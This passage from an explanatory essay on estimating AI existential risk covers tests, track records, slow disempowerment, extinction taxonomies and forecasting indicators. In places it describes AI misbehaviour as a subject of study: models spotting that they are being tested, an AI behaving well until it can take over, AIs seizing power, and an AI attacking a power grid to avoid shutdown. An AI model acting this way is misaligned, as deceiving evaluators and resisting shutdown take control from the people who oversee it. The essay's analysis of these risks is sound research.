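Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK institute replayed its scenario, but they more often remarked that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations of its August report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Cotra has a similar worry that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on the standard tests companies use to check whether models behave as intended.

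A low risk rating that depends on a model's weakness also becomes outdated as models improve. In the numerical example for Anthropic's formula, the hidden fault had a 2% chance of existing and a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if nobody intervened, and safeguards failed 50% of the time. If a stronger model raises the chance of catastrophe without intervention from 10% to 80%, the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model's goals. If the stronger model is also harder to monitor, so that safeguards fail 90% of the time, the risk is about 1.4%.

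How long a rating stays valid depends on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have tended to underestimate. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems able to overpower governments. METR's difficulty in finding hard enough tasks adds to the problem, because testers who can't find the limits of a model's abilities can't tell how far it is from being dangerous.

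Good behaviour might also fail to carry over from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The two views are consistent if the situations that matter most have not yet arisen. For example, Bostrom argued that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, in which case its record until then would look the same as that of an AI with good goals.

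A final difficulty is that rare failures may do most of the harm. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke) estimates the cost of mistakes in 25,400 sessions in which AI agents wrote code. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total cost. For 10,000 times as many sessions, one of the two curves that best fit the data predicts that the worst session would typically cost about $10,000, while the other predicts about $760,000. Estimating the risk of existential catastrophe would require extrapolating much further beyond the data.

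### What a good record is worth

The opposite argument is that companies have released one generation of AI after another without a catastrophe. Anthropic uses a version of it in both of its 2026 reports, where it expects new models not to have severe, widespread misalignment because its earlier ones did not turn out to have it. METR similarly counted the absence of reports about Opus 4.6 as evidence.

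The argument is sound if a world headed for catastrophe would probably have shown it by now. Suppose each new generation has a 20% chance of revealing a severe, persistent drive for power in such a world, and a 5% chance of appearing to do so in a safe one. Five generations without such a finding give a likelihood ratio of

(0.80 / 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.42,

which lowers a 10% risk to about 4.5%. Someone who refuses to lower their estimate at all must think that today's models would look just as safe in either kind of world. In that case, they should not treat the misbehaviour seen so far as strong evidence of danger either, unless they can explain why danger would show up in one way but not the other.

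The record of earlier models not causing a disaster is more useful when each generation is a small step from the last. METR considered Mythos 5 roughly in line with the existing trend, which makes experience with its predecessors more relevant. Mowshowitz, however, describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several normal releases, and a safe record over smaller steps provides only limited reassurance about a jump that large.

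How much tests can tell us about the risk also depends on how often a system would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani, posting as RohanS, is about 90% confident that current AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users want on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that early superintelligences will too. He thinks the existential risk would still exceed 10% in that case, because of the few remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he expects most of the risk to come from systems that consistently have bad goals, though rare lapses could make such systems more likely. Ordinary good behaviour is strong evidence of safety if Cotton-Barratt is right, but much of the risk would remain if Subramani is.

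The incidents of 2026 are also some evidence for the optimists' view, because people detected them and companies reacted. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps, the world learns too little from early failures and then loses control as those failures grow. A quick response makes both steps less likely, provided that the next failures are also visible and leave time to respond.

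## Slow catastrophes with many social causes

Tests of AI systems check a particular model for dangerous behaviour. A catastrophe might instead build up from the everyday use of many systems, none of which does anything alarming enough to make people stop. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that most writers on the subject neglect this possibility because they assume a catastrophe would happen in a single decisive moment.

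In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger brings it down. She compares this to climate change, where each emission does little harm but the total may change the climate irreversibly. The disruptions could come from fairly ordinary AI, so an existential catastrophe might happen without anyone building AGI.

Researchers normally treat misinformation, surveillance and job losses as serious but survivable social risks, and leave them out of p(doom) estimates. Kasirzadeh thinks some of them could belong there because of their possible combined effects. If she is right, existential and social risks can't be separated in the usual way.

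### How small disruptions could lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance, such as a fault in an AI model, spreads through connections, as the failure of one power station can spread through an electricity grid. It then grows, either because other systems build on the original error or because its effects feed back into its causes. For example, citizens' resistance to government surveillance may lead the government to watch them more closely. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

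A superintelligence could cause all of this alone. The more computing power it acquired, the better it would become at acquiring more, and it could reach almost every part of society. In the accumulative version, many AI systems each disrupt a few parts of society, and the damage grows where their effects interact.

Her example, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its ingredients, takes place in 2040. By then, AI has made society fragile in five ways:

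- Manipulation: AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and fake videos and stories have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals break in through household devices, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- Surveillance and loss of trust: democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people change their behaviour because they assume someone is watching.
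- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
- Rights infringement: AI systems single people out for unfair treatment, with little accountability.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. Riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and faults in AI systems disrupt healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

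The scenario shows how one crisis could worsen another. It is less convincing as an account of how harms accumulate, because simultaneous attacks on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society. It also doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to Covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere, but societies recovered from it. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spare no region, leaving no unaffected region to help the others, but an irreversible collapse also requires that nobody can rebuild later.

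### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a related danger that needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. It starts from the observation that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people influence them through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. But these institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. The paper argues that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

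Companies produce what people want because people have money, which they mostly earn by working. In the United States, pay is about 60% of economic output and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make things for them. A company that insists on human oversight may lose out to one that doesn't. The change can also begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone, since people have little reason to spend years learning a job they expect machines to take.

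Culture has depended on people too, because ideas spread from person to person. An ideology that destroyed its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, that limit no longer holds. AI could also discover what persuades people or gets them addicted faster than people learn to resist it.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on the profits of AI to today's rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and have less need to respond to their citizens. Human soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that relies on machines would not face that risk. Elections might continue, but with less and less effect on what the state does.

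Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would shift the burden. People would depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This could all happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

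The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people become richer but control a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. The early stages might look like success. In a simple model from the same paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so someone watching only wages would see little sign of trouble until it was nearly too late.

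Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and quote an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024, he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade, so "gradual" can still mean within twenty years. The dates and the 50% are one person's judgment and don't follow from the argument about incentives.

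### How the kinds of risk compare

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment both build up slowly, but they end differently, so the table lists them separately.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One event, such as a superintelligence seizing control | A shock that a stronger society would survive | None needed |
| Speed | Abrupt | Slow weakening, then a rapid collapse | Slow throughout |
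| Who acts | One very powerful AI, or a few working together | Many AI systems, companies, governments and criminals with no common plan | Companies, states and individuals following ordinary incentives |
| Evidence available now | Tests for deception, resistance to control and dangerous abilities | Records of cybercrime, job losses, surveillance and other separate harms | Changes in workers' share of income and in who makes decisions |
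| Main obstacle to an estimate | No precedent | The harms interact, and society may have hidden thresholds | No agreed measure of influence, and no example of a society that doesn't need people |

These speeds are only typical, and a single risk can change speed partway through. A superintelligence might spend years gaining people's trust before it acted, and an accumulative collapse could be over in weeks once it began. Baum's reply to the review of estimation methods had already named catastrophes that unfold at different speeds as a complication.

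*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Much of the work of managing it would therefore come after developers release a model, in deciding how society uses AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. Even a perfect test of one model would reveal little about this risk.

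Slow harms are also harder to notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that they can develop through repeated use and feedback between systems without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. People can picture a machine uprising much more easily than a slow decline in how well a society makes decisions, so they may give the uprising more attention. Survey respondents may also overestimate its probability relative to that of a slow decline for the same reason.

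Some early evidence gives reason to expect AI to weaken some systems. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that using AI to maximise efficiency can remove the variety and spare capacity that help a system survive a shock. An expert on food and water security told the researchers that farmers who rely too heavily on any one technology become less resilient. This evidence does not show how fast resilience is declining, and AI may strengthen other systems by spotting problems sooner.

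*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models. It distinguishes disempowerment from deferring to an AI, which can be sensible. It also suggests how individual cases might lead to the larger problem. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work no longer reflects human values, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Researchers can study this step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument now, although a person who follows bad advice today can usually stop, unlike humanity after permanent disempowerment.

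### Why the parts don't add up

Unlike decisive risk, accumulative risk has parts that analysts can measure, such as cyberattacks and unemployment, but it is difficult to turn these measurements into a probability of collapse.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a society faces one major shock every year and has a capacity c to absorb it. The chance that a year's shock exceeds this capacity, causing a collapse from which the society never recovers, is

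P(shock exceeds capacity) = e^(−c).

If the capacity stays at 10, the chance of collapse is about 0.0045% a year. Over 50 years, it comes to

1 − (1 − e^(−10))^50 ≈ 0.2%.

Now suppose AI weakens the society, so that its capacity falls steadily from 10 in the first year to 5 in the last. The shocks are no worse than before, but the chance of collapse within 50 years rises to about 6.7%. Nearly two-thirds of that risk comes in the last ten years.

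The declining society has a 99.5% chance of surviving the first 25 of the 50 years, compared with 99.9% for the stable one, so its survival to that point is almost no evidence that its capacity isn't falling. But there would still be time to act. If people stopped the decline after 25 years, without restoring what was lost, the risk over the whole 50 years would be about 1.8%.

In the same model, studying each harm separately and adding the results gives a total that is far too low, even if each study is correct. If five disruptions each reduce the capacity by 1, any one alone would raise the yearly risk from 0.0045% to about 0.012%. Adding all five increases to the original risk gives about 0.044% a year. But the five together reduce the capacity to 5, where the yearly risk is 0.67%, about 15 times as high.

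Feedback causes another error. Suppose every unit of economic damage causes f units of political damage, and every unit of political damage causes f units of economic damage. One initial unit of damage then grows to a total of

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f).

The total is 5 units if f is 0.8 and 10 units if f is 0.9, so a small error in measuring the connection can double the estimate. If f reaches 1, the damage grows without limit.

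Real societies don't have a single measurable capacity. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) stresses that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A country with excellent hospitals and poor computer security might handle a pandemic well and a cyberattack badly. A serious model would need to include several capacities and describe how a loss in one affects the others. It would also need a separate probability of recovery, which this illustration sets to zero. Kasirzadeh recommends simulating such interactions on a computer, but that requires values for quantities like f, and there is little data for estimating them.

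### Survivors who are still in danger

Cappelen and colleagues describe four survival stories and count humanity as saved if any one of them comes true. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh objects that this works for decisive risk but miscounts survival when the risk is accumulative. If AI stops improving before it can destroy humanity, they count this as a technical plateau in which humanity survives. But companies and governments could keep connecting existing AI to more and more of society, and a shock could still make the whole system collapse.

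Including slow catastrophes could raise an estimate substantially. The moderate optimist in the earlier table gave a technical plateau a 50% chance and arrived at a 6.25% probability of doom. If that person also thought a slow catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening after a plateau, their estimate would rise by five percentage points to 11.25%.

Vredenburgh compares this kind of catastrophe to a financial crisis, which no single bank sets out to cause. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. For a long time this seemed harmless because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, and there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough across the system, a shock that the banks would once have absorbed could bring many of them down together.

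This weakens another survival story, in which an accident frightens governments into banning AI. A system that copes well with every shock until it reaches a tipping point may never give a useful warning. Vredenburgh therefore puts more weight on testing the system before it fails. Since the financial crisis, central banks have increasingly relied on stress tests, which calculate whether banks would have enough money to survive a sudden shock. Nobody has an equivalent test for a whole society's dependence on AI. It would be harder to design because regulators know roughly what a bank owns and owes, but have no similar record of most of a society's vulnerabilities.

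She also explains why sensible decisions might add up to a bad outcome. Suppose 1,000 separate uses of AI each add 0.005 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A regulator who judged them one at a time might reasonably approve every one, because each has obvious benefits and adds little risk. Together, they would add 5 percentage points, enough to make caution seem necessary.

Anyone who adds slow risks to an estimate has to avoid counting some futures twice. Sienicki and Sienicki do this by dividing existential outcomes according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe has also happened:

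P(existential outcome) = P(outcome with a catastrophe) + P(outcome without one).

The first term is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that it leads to an existential outcome. The second covers futures not counted in the first, such as a peaceful but permanent loss of influence.

For example, someone might estimate a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 20% chance that it becomes existential, which gives 2%. They might also estimate a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment. Adding these gives 6%, but if a quarter of the disempowerment cases would follow a catastrophe, the sum counts one percentage point twice, and the correct total is 5%.

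Under this division, both decisive and accumulative risks can fall in either term. Kasirzadeh's scenario contains a catastrophe, so it belongs in the first term, while a superintelligence that took power suddenly without much bloodshed would belong in the second. The tournaments' forecasts of mass death are evidence only about the first term. Anyone who uses them to estimate the whole existential risk is in effect assuming that the second term is zero, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that people who make this assumption should state it explicitly. The causes behind the two terms can also interact, since a society that has handed most of its decisions to AI may be less able to stop a catastrophe.

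### Forecasts for democracy and cybercrime

The Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey of the LEAP panel asked about two of the trends in these accounts, one of which was democratic backsliding. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected about the same number of authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of at least four, which would mean two of today's eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian, and a 5% chance of five or more.

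Those who forecast higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict. However, the comparison is between rapid progress and an unspecified alternative, so it doesn't show the difference between rapid and slow progress. The 25% figure also isn't the probability of permanent disempowerment, because countries have returned to democracy before, and even if four of the ten largest economies had authoritarian governments, most would still be free.

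*AI-amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index that tries to measure how vulnerable each country is now. One of its five pathways is close to the argument about taxes, since a state depends less on broad income tax when AI replaces many workers. The index is an early pilot, and a high score would identify a country to watch but would not give the probability that its democracy fails.

The panel did compare slow and rapid progress for cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The table shows the median expert's forecasts of reported losses.

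| AI progress up to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Fraud losses in 2031 would be 52% higher with rapid AI progress, and the experts gave them a one-in-four chance of reaching at least $93 billion in that case. Many forecasters expected deepfakes and personalised messages to make fraud easier. But losses would more than double even if progress were slow, so the pace of progress accounts for only part of the rise.

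Even $93 billion is well under 1% of the American economy. Cybercrime on that scale would hurt many people without bringing society close to collapse, though the dollar total is weak evidence of whether a single attack could shut down a power grid. The panel did think smaller disasters were likely, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes. Such an event might trigger an accumulative catastrophe, or alert people in time to prevent one.

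These forecasts can't simply be combined into a probability of slow catastrophe. An authoritarian government might suppress cybercrime or sponsor it, and the panel's separate medians don't show which the experts had in mind.

### Would societies adapt?

The strongest reason to doubt that slow harms are existential is that people have time to respond to them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only the feedback that worsens the harm, so the societies they describe slide towards disaster without much opposition. In the simple feedback model above, if each unit of damage provoked reforms that removed half a unit, one unit of initial damage would shrink to about 0.67 units instead of growing.

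Jedlička gives many examples of resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Countries also differ. The European Union's stronger protection for workers may soften the shock of job losses, while China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence is less likely than many different outcomes.

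He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance may also cause trouble. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. If frightened citizens clash violently with those who profit from AI, the slow scenarios will have been wrong about how events unfold, but the world may not be any safer. His criticism is therefore a better reason to lower the probability of one particular scenario than to lower the estimate of total risk by the same amount.

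Kulveit and colleagues reply to the general objection by arguing that the usual means of resistance depend on people being needed. A strike puts pressure on an employer who can't replace the strikers. A revolution often succeeds when soldiers refuse to shoot. AI could weaken both, and it could help a government predict and prevent protests. A country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence might also fall behind countries that didn't.

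Sienicki and Sienicki take a position between the two. Aviation, medicine, finance and nuclear power all developed rules and professional standards in response to danger, which is substantial evidence that institutions can adapt. But institutions can improve and still fall behind, so this doesn't settle whether they will adapt to AI well enough or soon enough. Even so, anyone who claims that the outcome is existential has to show more than a long period of harm.

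History therefore counts heavily against estimates as high as Critch's 50%, which leave little room for an effective response. It offers less reassurance about what would happen after people had lost most of their bargaining power, because past reformers nearly always had labour, taxes or military service to withhold. The chance of regaining influence is therefore one of the most important numbers in an estimate. With a 30% chance that people will lose most of their influence to AI this century, the existential risk from this route is 3% if they have a 90% chance of eventually regaining it, and 27% if they have only a 10% chance.

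## Scenarios, indicators and questions that can be settled

Someone who says that humanity has a 10% chance of regaining lost influence might have to wait a century to find out how good the estimate was. In the meantime, people can make such claims easier to examine by writing out how a catastrophe might happen, looking for earlier events that would make it more or less likely, or building numerical models of harms that AI already causes.

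### Five kinds of extinction story

People who hear that AI might kill everyone often ask how. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains five stories about how it could happen. Andrew Critch, an researcher, gave a 50% chance to a gradual handover of control that ends in extinction. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician, announced in 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

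Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort such events by who, if anyone, intended to kill.

| Who intends to kill | The story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, take over work and politics, and replace farmland with solar panels, so people starve |
| States | Armies give drones fixed rules for retaliation, and small border violations grow into a world war that nobody can stop |
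| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a pathogen after vaccinating its staff |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack on humanity in a simulated world until the plan works |
| AI | A social media AI obtains a stolen copy of an AGI, and the two take over and eventually use people as raw material |

Any omnicide must fall into at least one class, and Critch and Tsimerman put each event in the first class that fits. No event is counted twice, so anyone who has a probability for each class can add them to get the total risk. If each of the five classes had a 1% chance, the total would be 5%. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities.

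The classification also shows how much of the risk an objection addresses. Gowers recalls that his main argument in early 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. That argument applies only to the last row, because in the other four either people supply the intention or nobody has one.

Although the list of classes is complete, it has only one example of each, and a measure that prevents the example may do nothing to prevent other stories in the same class. Deciding which class a story belongs to also takes judgement. In the first story, robots deliberately kill violent protesters, but it still counts as unintentional because most people die of hunger and other side effects of the machine economy. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and their subject excludes permanent disempowerment that leaves people alive.

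### Why detail misleads

In the last story, a robot brings a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, who then hands over the AGI's source code. This helps a reader imagine how the theft could happen. But a theft that involves a robot and a bag of cash can't be more probable than a theft by any method at all, because the second description includes the first. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

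The detailed version can still seem more likely because each event helps explain the next and the whole sequence is easy to picture. Judging it more probable than the general version is called the conjunction fallacy.

A scenario's probability falls quickly as details are added. If a scenario has ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. If each must also happen in a stated year, and has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance falls to about 0.01%.

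An outcome can be likely even if every story about how it happens is far-fetched. Suppose 1,000 stories end in extinction, at most one of them can come true, and each has a 0.01% chance. Together they make extinction 10% likely. The probability of one story is therefore a poor estimate of the probability of its ending. Stories are more useful for checking whether each step is possible and working out what people would notice along the way.

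### *AI 2027* and what happened next

A scenario with dates can be checked as the dates pass. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk at 65% and 30% respectively. The scenario splits into two endings, "race" and "slowdown", at a decision near the end of 2027 that may determine whether humanity survives.

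The writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. These are compatible, because someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, give every other year less, and still have a median of 2030.

The writers' organisation, AI Futures Project, has graded the scenario's early predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. The figure depends on the weighting, as seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, and a plain average of all 15 gives 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) repeated the exercise in August and arrived at 70–90%. The table shows some predictions from both rounds.

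| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company by late 2025 | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| Company valuations of $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October |
| Rivals three to nine months behind the leader | Top American companies within about two months of one another |
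| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |

Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what the writers counted. In August they dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the clearest misses. Their largest remaining error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure.

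By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that AI's contribution to AI progress was ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that estimate is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead. They all now expect that during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, a company will prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. This large change rests heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

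The writers graded themselves, so outside opinions are useful. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* collects evidence for and against each prediction, but it uses the writers' own grades as one point of reference. Forecasters at FutureSearch had expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later they thought many of its specific predictions had come close. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little. The scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it did well by comparison.

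This record provides evidence about the speed of AI progress but almost none about whether humanity survives. The two endings start from roughly the same premises, so events before the decision in late 2027 are about equally likely under either ending, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Some of the predictions were also hard to grade. One described companies training models to follow a written specification, which the writers admit was already happening when they published. Another was that ordinary use would produce no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24. The graders could not decide whether the 2025 "MechaHitler" episode counted, because users had partly provoked it.

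### Choosing questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for nearer events that experts would treat as signs of danger, and defined them precisely enough that someone could later determine whether they had happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change this estimate, usually for three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event, they gave the probability of extinction if it happened. The result is a conditional tree, a simple kind of Bayesian network.

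The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the most promising questions went into a longer survey of the same eight people and 11 experts.

A good indicator has to be reasonably likely and also make a large difference. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10%. They think some event has a 20% chance of happening, and that it would raise their estimate to 30%, while its absence would lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because

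0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The estimate would rise by 20 points if the event happened and fall by 5 if it didn't, so the expected size of the change is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

Half of the eight-point expected change comes from the case where the event doesn't happen. A more dramatic event might raise the estimate to 60% but have only a 2% chance of happening. Its absence would lower the estimate to about 9%, and the expected change would be only two points.

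McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by a related measure, the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. A score of 100% would mean that the answer removed all of it. With uncertainty measured by entropy, the standard measure in information theory, the first event above scores about 14% and the second about 5%. Using a share allows comparisons between people with very different starting estimates, since someone who starts at 0.1% can never expect to move by eight points.

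### What the experts and superforecasters found informative

The table gives average scores for some of the questions. The experts did not answer the one about a million deaths.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2030, AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.3% | 0.2% |
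| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the danger | 6.3% | – |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, but safety looks very difficult and gets too little political attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that also passes tests of alignment | 0.4% | 14.7% |

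Both groups ranked the first event highest among the questions for 2030. AI systems would meet its criteria if, for example, they kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Overall, the superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while the experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether AI was aligned.

The same answer can also lead people to change their estimates in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimates by half, and the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome as a sign that there might be no AGI at all.

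Most of the scores depend on very few people. For the first event, one superforecaster accounted for most of the group's high average. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's extinction estimate came from scenarios in which AI had first shut people out in this way. Of the other seven, three said the event would not change their estimates, and one would lower theirs.

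Four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between the questions' scores was statistically significant. The first round of filtering may also have discarded good questions. As a check, the researchers had kept one randomly chosen low-ranked question, about AI independently making over $1 million of purchases a year, and it came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

There is better evidence that the method beats the usual way of choosing questions. FRI compared its questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, FRI's were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters, a statistically significant difference.

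Indicators are more useful in combination. The superforecasters considered four together: the first event in the table, the million deaths, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and experts concluding that pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be practical and cheap to make. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four happened and fall to about 0.3 times that value if none did.

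These are people's predictions of how they would react, and they may actually react differently. Between the main survey and the one about combinations, less than a year apart, two of the eight superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. When the 2030 questions resolve, FRI can check whether forecasters update as they expected to. The public can make the same kind of forecast on Metaculus, where *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the extinction question with each of the four indicators.

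### A harm that people could live to score

In its mid-2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the probability of an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecasts were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Unlike extinction, such an event would leave people alive to score the forecasts. If it happens, a forecast of 70% gets a Brier penalty of 0.09 and a forecast of 35% gets 0.42.

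Assuming the event happens, the panel's experts and superforecasters both gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so forecasters may learn something within a few years. Superforecasters are usually much less worried than experts about extinction, but they thought this smaller harm was more likely than the experts did.

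A question that is easy to settle may provide little evidence about extinction risk. Suppose someone with a 10% estimate of extinction risk agrees with the experts' 62% probability for the event, and would raise their extinction estimate to 11% if it happened. They would then lower the estimate to about 8.4% if it didn't, so the expected size of the change is only 1.2 percentage points. The threshold also covers very different events. A faulty autopilot that caused a crash killing 50 people and an AI that attacked a power grid to avoid a shutdown would both count, but only the second would be much evidence about loss of control. A forecaster who cares about extinction should therefore decide in advance which kinds of event would change their mind.

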